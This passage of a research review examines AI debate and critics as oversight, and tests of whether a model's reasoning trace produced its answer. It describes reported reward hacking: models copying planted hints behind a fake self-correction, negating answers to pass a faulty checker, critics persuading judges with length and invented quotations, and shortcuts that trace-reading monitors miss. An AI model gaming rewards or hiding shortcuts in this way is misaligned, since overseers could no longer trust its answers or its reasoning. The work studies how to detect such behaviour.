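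This result complicates an earlier one, in which a reward for three lines of written working accompanied a large gain on school mathematics. In that experiment, a program checked the final answer, so a tidy but wrong solution always lost reward. Here a judge had to decide whether the answer was correct, and visible structure did not make its decisions more accurate.

### Does the critic need training?

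Debate training costs more than the baseline and is harder to run, so it would be useful to know whether an untrained critic is good enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 with a cheaper stand-in for training called best-of-n. Instead of updating a model, the method samples many answers and shifts probability toward those that the judge scores highly. If an answer ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

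$$P = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of 50 answers, the top one has a 2 percent chance of being selected with one draw and an 18 percent chance with ten. The critic instead favors the critiques that lower the judge's score most. The group can therefore vary the pressure on the generator and the critic separately, which is difficult during training.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write both the answers and the critiques, and a smaller Qwen model as the judge. It covered 28 questions in programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, selecting answers only for the judge's approval raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, even when the critic was not optimized. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy on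 any of the three tasks.

Letting the generator reply to the critique helped further with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Some of these gains could come from the extra text alone, so the group also gave the generator as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate was still better for programming and puzzles, but thinking longer was better for proofs.

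Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that weren't trained alongside the generator did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. The methods could explain the difference. Best-of-n treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question can't carry over to the next. In training it can, and a fixed critic may stop detecting it. Arcadia Alignment also says its samples were too small to detect a modest benefit from a better critic, and its questions may have been too easy to need one.

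### Arguments that are too hard to refute

Refuting a lie can be at least as hard as sustaining one. A dishonest debater can break an argument into many smaller claims and hide the error in one that nobody can feasibly check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives the example of a debater who turns simple arithmetic into questions about large prime numbers. On a factual question, a debater might base the case for "Horsham" on a letter that neither the opponent nor the judge can obtain.

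Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different game to deal with this. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. An estimator gives the probability that each is true, and the prover then picks one to examine further, ideally where the estimate is furthest off. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to check. The estimator can protect itself without finding the hidden error by giving honest probabilities, including low confidence where it can't tell.

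In theory, honesty is each model's best strategy when the other is also playing its best. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the proposal, this holds even when both models have similar computing power. The guarantee assumes that an argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities.

Guan and Hou tried to train small Llama models to play this game on QuALITY questions, with larger models checking the final claims. For a claim with truth value y (1 if true, 0 if false) and an estimate p, the estimator's reward was

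$$r = -(y-p)^2$$

An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets −0.25 whether the claim is true or false. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates stayed close to 0.5 throughout, and the prover's smaller claims had little connection to the original claim. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed from that of the untrained model.

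Guan and Hou conclude that models exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative play, and they blame the structure of the game rather than the scale of the experiment. Their results don't support so strong a claim. The prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything. The main runs lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth one, for at most 20 updates. The researchers also kept the debates shallow and did not test hidden errors. The experiment shows that small models don't learn this game easily, but the protocol's defense against obfuscation is still untested.

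### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied what predicts whether a critic will help, without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged it. Without debate, the proposer argued for its answer unopposed. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model decided whether it agreed with the answer, then argued for its own view. Unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, this copy could agree with the proposer.

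The measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
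| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. As in the short-story experiments, later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

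The three successful pairings met two conditions, and the other two pairings met neither. The critic was better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge was when reading only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Because the two conditions always occurred together, the experiment can't show whether one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which could explain their success instead. Elasky and colleagues treat the need for these conditions as a hypothesis, and five pairings are too few to confirm it.

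A critic that is wrong can make the judge less accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that judges' recall, roughly the share of cases they identified correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong for the larger Qwen pair, and from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, so part of the drop would have occurred anyway. The judge and critic in each pair also came from the same model family, and related models may make the same mistakes.

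Mistakes that both debaters share could be a serious problem for factual questions. A critic that also believes Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* has no good objection to the wrong answer, "Horsham", where he was born. It can also object sincerely and plausibly to the correct answer, "London", where Mary Shelley was born. The critic would need a source to discover its error.

A critic may also find a real error that doesn't settle the verdict. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct. If a trace names Mary Wollstonecraft as the author and still answers "London", a critic can expose the false hop, but the judge should accept the answer. Their reward can therefore reinforce the false hop, just as an outcome reward can. The rule also makes the judge's job harder, because after spotting a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still has to work out the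 correct answer itself.

### Human and model judges on factual claims

The most direct evidence about factual claims comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The five human experiments had 507 participants.

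The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, one pair of statements concerned American policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and someone who thought such aircraft had never existed would be inclined to pick the false one. This design lets researchers measure whether debate corrects false beliefs or undermines true ones.

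| Judge | Before (%) | After (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| People, one persuader | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |

Debate helped people, but arguments from a single persuader did not. The results for model judges were mixed. In the table, one model improved and another probably got worse, though neither was told to hold a particular belief. Most settings showed no gain comparable to the human one. The models in the table also knew far more than the people at the start, so they had less room to improve and more true beliefs to lose.

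Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit for people carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy from 50.6 to 58.4 percent had a p-value of 1.0, so it provides no real evidence of transfer. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no form of group judgment significantly improved the models' accuracy.

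Even the human result would make a weak reward. With a judge that is right 57.6 percent of the time, the debater defending the true statement would win only 15.2 percentage points more often than the one defending the false statement (57.6 versus 42.4 percent). A model could learn from that difference, but slowly, and only if the true side kept winning more often.

Nobody has tested whether an opposing debater would make the judge's reward more reliable, because the study involved no training. The debaters argued as instructed, without practice at persuading these judges. A model rewarded for winning such debates might learn which false arguments people find convincing, just as the critics in the mathematics experiments learned to use length, capitals and invented quotations.

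## How can one tell whether written reasoning produced the answer?

A judge, critic or step scorer is given only the text of a reasoning trace, which alone can't show whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. A model can copy an answer from a hint and then write a plausible derivation of it. Researchers therefore alter traces and measure how the answer changes. Most of their experiments use math problems, and some use programming, science problems or mazes.

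### True claims, sound steps and dependence

The claims in a reasoning trace can be true, its steps can follow from one another, and the model's answer can depend on the trace. A trace can have any one of these properties without the others. All three traces below answer "London" to the *Frankenstein* question.

| Trace | Claims true? | Steps follow? | Answer depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The novel came out in 1818. The first edition named no author. So the author was born in London." The model also answers "London" without this text. | Yes | No | No |
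| "Mary Wollstonecraft wrote it. She was born in London. So the answer is London." The model also answers "London" without this text. | No | Yes | No |
| "Percy Shelley wrote it, so the author was born in London." Without this text, the model answers "Bath". | No | No | Yes |

In the last case, the surname might prompt the model to recall Mary Shelley's birthplace, even though the sentence is about her husband.

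A careful reader can check the first two properties, but models often check them badly. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked nine reasoning models to grade mathematical solutions with correct answers and flawed reasoning. The researchers had shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the question or made the argument circular. Each model solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems, but they caught between 25.2 percent (o1) and 83.4 percent (Claude Fable 5) of the flawed solutions.

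In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution gave the correct answer, 20 trucks, but justified it by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and cited an equation that wasn't in it. Process reward models failed in similar ways. In open-weight models, replacing the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one often reversed the verdict, so the lenient grades were partly due to the correct answer.

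### Cutting, altering and resampling

Testing whether the answer depends on the trace requires changing the trace. The simplest test, truncation, stops the trace partway and makes the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of the trace as at the end, it probably didn't need the rest. A model that answers "London" before its trace has named the author of *Frankenstein* may have made both hops without writing them down, or may have guessed, since London is a good guess for any English writer.

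Another test alters a step and lets the model continue. If a researcher changes "Mary Shelley" to "Bram Stoker", who was born in Dublin, a model that relies on the written name should answer "Dublin". A model that still answers "London" may have ignored the name or noticed the error and corrected it, and the test can't show which. The altered step may also be something the model would never write, so the model's reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

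Resampling avoids that last problem by using the model's own alternatives. The researcher goes back to the point before a step, lets the model write new continuations, and compares their answers with those from continuations that keep the step. Suppose 19 of 20 continuations from "Mary Shelley wrote it" end in "London". When the model rewrites that sentence 20 times, 18 rewrites name her again and end in "London", while two name Percy Shelley and end in "Horsham". Accuracy falls only from 95 to 90 percent, so the sentence looks unimportant, even though both rewrites that changed its meaning also changed the answer. Researchers therefore need to separate rewrites that change the meaning from those that keep it, and may need many samples to get enough that change it.

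These tests measure only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A trace that wrongly names Mary Wollstonecraft as the author could pass all of them if the model used her name to reach "London".

### Early answers that reveal a shortcut

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used truncation to detect reward hacking. They reasoned that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one should be able to get its reward after very little of its reasoning trace.

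To test this, researchers planted loopholes in training tasks. In mathematics, they put the correct answer before the question, where it looked like a problem number, or used a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. In programming, they included a solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, or rewarded any program containing the word "else". They then trained models with reinforcement learning until the models earned more reward than those trained without the loophole.

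One problem asks how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. The correct answer, 24, was placed before the question as a hint. The trained model first worked out a different answer, then appeared to correct itself and gave 24. Without the hint, it answered 48 and made no correction. With the hint, it could already give 24 when its reasoning was cut off early, so the apparent self-correction wasn't the source of the answer.

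The method, called TRACE, cuts each response at several points and makes the model answer. In mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and averages their rewards. If R(t) is the average reward after a fraction t of the trace, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt$$

Here are two invented examples, with straight lines drawn between the cuts:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
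|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Model copies the hint | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

The detector flags a response if its score is above the model's average before training. To find out which responses used a shortcut, the researchers replaced the right hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. When the checker was faulty, they regraded the same response with a sound one.

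TRACE was compared with a monitor, a larger model that read the traces and looked for cheating. Both were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that were flagged. In one test of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in programming, while the monitor scored about 0.7 and less than 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only part of the training data had a loophole.

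The monitor had particular trouble detecting when models exploited the faulty checker. Some models wrote an ordinary solution and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. TRACE detected these models because their early answers were negative too. The monitor did better when the model had to do some work to use the hint, such as evaluating 3 × 3 + 3 instead of copying 12, because the model then had to write the calculation down.

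A model can reach a correct answer early without cheating. Wang and colleagues note that it can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, or may keep writing long after it has solved an easy problem. They expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach models to hide the shortcut until the end of the trace. All these loopholes were planted, so loopholes that arise naturally may be harder to detect.

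The method works poorly on ordinary factual questions. A model that has learned where Mary Shelley was born can answer immediately and honestly and score high, while a model equally confident in the wrong town scores low because its early answers earn no reward.

### Early commitment to an answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured how settled the answer is instead of whether it is right, so their method needs no answer key. After each step, it makes the model answer and looks at the probability p of each possible next token. Confidence is the negative entropy of those probabilities:

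$$C = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

C is zero when the model is certain and falls as it becomes less sure. A model that gives "London" a probability of 0.9 and "Horsham" 0.1 has a C of −0.33, while an even split gives −0.69. Confidence tended to be high from the start when a model used a shortcut and to rise gradually when it didn't.

The table shows F1 scores for detecting shortcuts by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The stated hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value.

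| Task and shortcut | Monitor reading the trace | TRACE | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, disguised hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, disguised hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

If half the responses in a test were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67, so several of these results are weak. Early confidence did better than TRACE mainly on code, and it took less than half a second per response, compared with about four seconds for TRACE. The researchers chose the cut-off for both methods using labeled examples, which a developer who doesn't know about a loophole wouldn't have.

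They also found that leading reward models often accepted correct answers reached by shortcuts. When they attached a written warning to the responses their detector flagged, the reward models favored honest solutions more. But like TRACE, the detector would have trouble with factual recall, because a model that simply knows the answer also commits to it early.

### Right answers by wrong methods

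A model may also take a shortcut that it describes openly. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for what it calls solution hacking, which means reaching the right answer by search, guesswork or recall when the problem was meant to test a derivation. The rate of solution hacking was 2.2 percent on textbook problems, 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On the two harder levels, the share of correct answers that involved a hack ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

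Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, judged the solutions by majority vote without seeing the reference answers. When one of them had written the solution, only the other two judged it, and both had to agree before it counted as a hack. The researchers calibrated the panel on solutions labeled by experts with PhDs, and it agreed with the experts on 75.4 percent of them. It missed 39 percent of the hacks the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions.

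Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false alarms. That was true in the labeled sample, where about a third of the items were hacks, but in a set with few hacks, the false alarms could outnumber the misses. A separate correction for the three strongest models, using an earlier judge, raised the estimates in all three subjects, so the overall rates are probably too low. This is less certain for the models with the lowest rates.

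Some of the hacks were mathematically sound. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until their product matched. The match proves the answer because every whole number has only one prime factorization. The claims were true, the steps were valid and the search produced the answer, but the model didn't use the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Another model, asked to identify a thallium salt, recalled one compound and checked that its metal content matched. That check doesn't establish the answer, because the model didn't rule out the alternatives.

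The researchers also told three models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they couldn't derive the answer. Under the strictest prompt, the share of responses with shortcuts fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, and abstentions rose from zero to 22.5 percent. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

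Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages these shortcuts, because training on outcomes rewards a lucky guess but not giving up. They trained no models to test this. Newer models mostly hacked less. The rate fell from 49.5 percent for GPT-5.1 to 37.0 percent for GPT-5.4. In the Claude Opus line, it fell from 50.3 percent for version 4.5 to 20.4 percent for 4.7, then rose to 35.2 percent for 4.8. Training changed in many ways between versions, so these trends neither confirm nor refute the conjecture.

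Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't suit factual recall. An early version flagged 75.5 percent of solutions to knowledge questions, which models are meant to answer from memory.

### Training on corrupted traces

If models learn from the content of a reasoning trace, training on wrong content should hurt them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They corrupted about 4,600 mathematical traces in different ways and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

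| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| All end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Reflection words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

The paper concludes that structure matters and content doesn't, but its evidence for the claim about structure is stronger. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps, and accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. The model also knew arithmetic before this training, so it could learn from the traces how to organize a solution while doing the calculations itself.

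The experiment does show that a model can imitate the form of reasoning without its function. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92 percent of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, and its accuracy was no better than before training. A reward for reflection words would have reinforced those openings even though accuracy had not improved.

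Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. For some models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from a different maze.

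| Training mazes and traces | Same type of maze solved (%) | Cave-like mazes solved (%) | Correct paths with a valid trace, same type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, no traces | 10.0 | 0.1 | none written |
| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| Without loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 62.1 | 81.1 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 95.4 | 0.0 |

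Models trained on irrelevant traces did as well as or better than those trained on correct ones, and far better than a model trained on paths alone. The experiment doesn't show why. The extra text may give a model more computation before it outputs a path, or practice with any search trace may teach it how grids work. Valmeekam and colleagues think the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it.

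Further GRPO training that rewarded only correct paths raised the accuracy of the model trained on random walls and correct traces from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. In the model trained on mazes without loops, however, both figures rose.

These results may not carry over to factual questions. A maze, like most mathematics problems, contains everything needed to solve it, even when the trace is wrong. In a multi-hop question, the trace can supply a name that the next hop needs, so writing "Percy Shelley" instead of "Mary Shelley" can lead the model to the wrong town. False facts may also be more harmful to imitate than random digits, which contradict arithmetic the model has learned well. Li and colleagues used only mathematics to test the models they trained on corrupted traces. But Valmeekam and colleagues mention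 similar results from a companion study of question answering, so these differences may matter less than they seem to.

### A trace can help without explaining

Training may have succeeded even if the trace is unfaithful. A model may use the text as working space in a way no reader can follow, just as the maze models found correct paths after writing about the wrong maze. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that such results are unsurprising, because most of this training rewards the solution regardless of the text before it.

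How much this matters depends on what the reasoning trace is for. If a developer only wants correct answers and discards the trace, accuracy on new questions is the right test. If people will read the trace as an explanation, or a monitor will search it for misconduct, a misleading trace is a fault even when the answer is right.

The maze models and the models that copied hints both wrote traces that didn't explain their answers, but they also differed in accuracy on new questions. The maze models could solve mazes they had never seen, while the hint-copying models failed when the hint was wrong.
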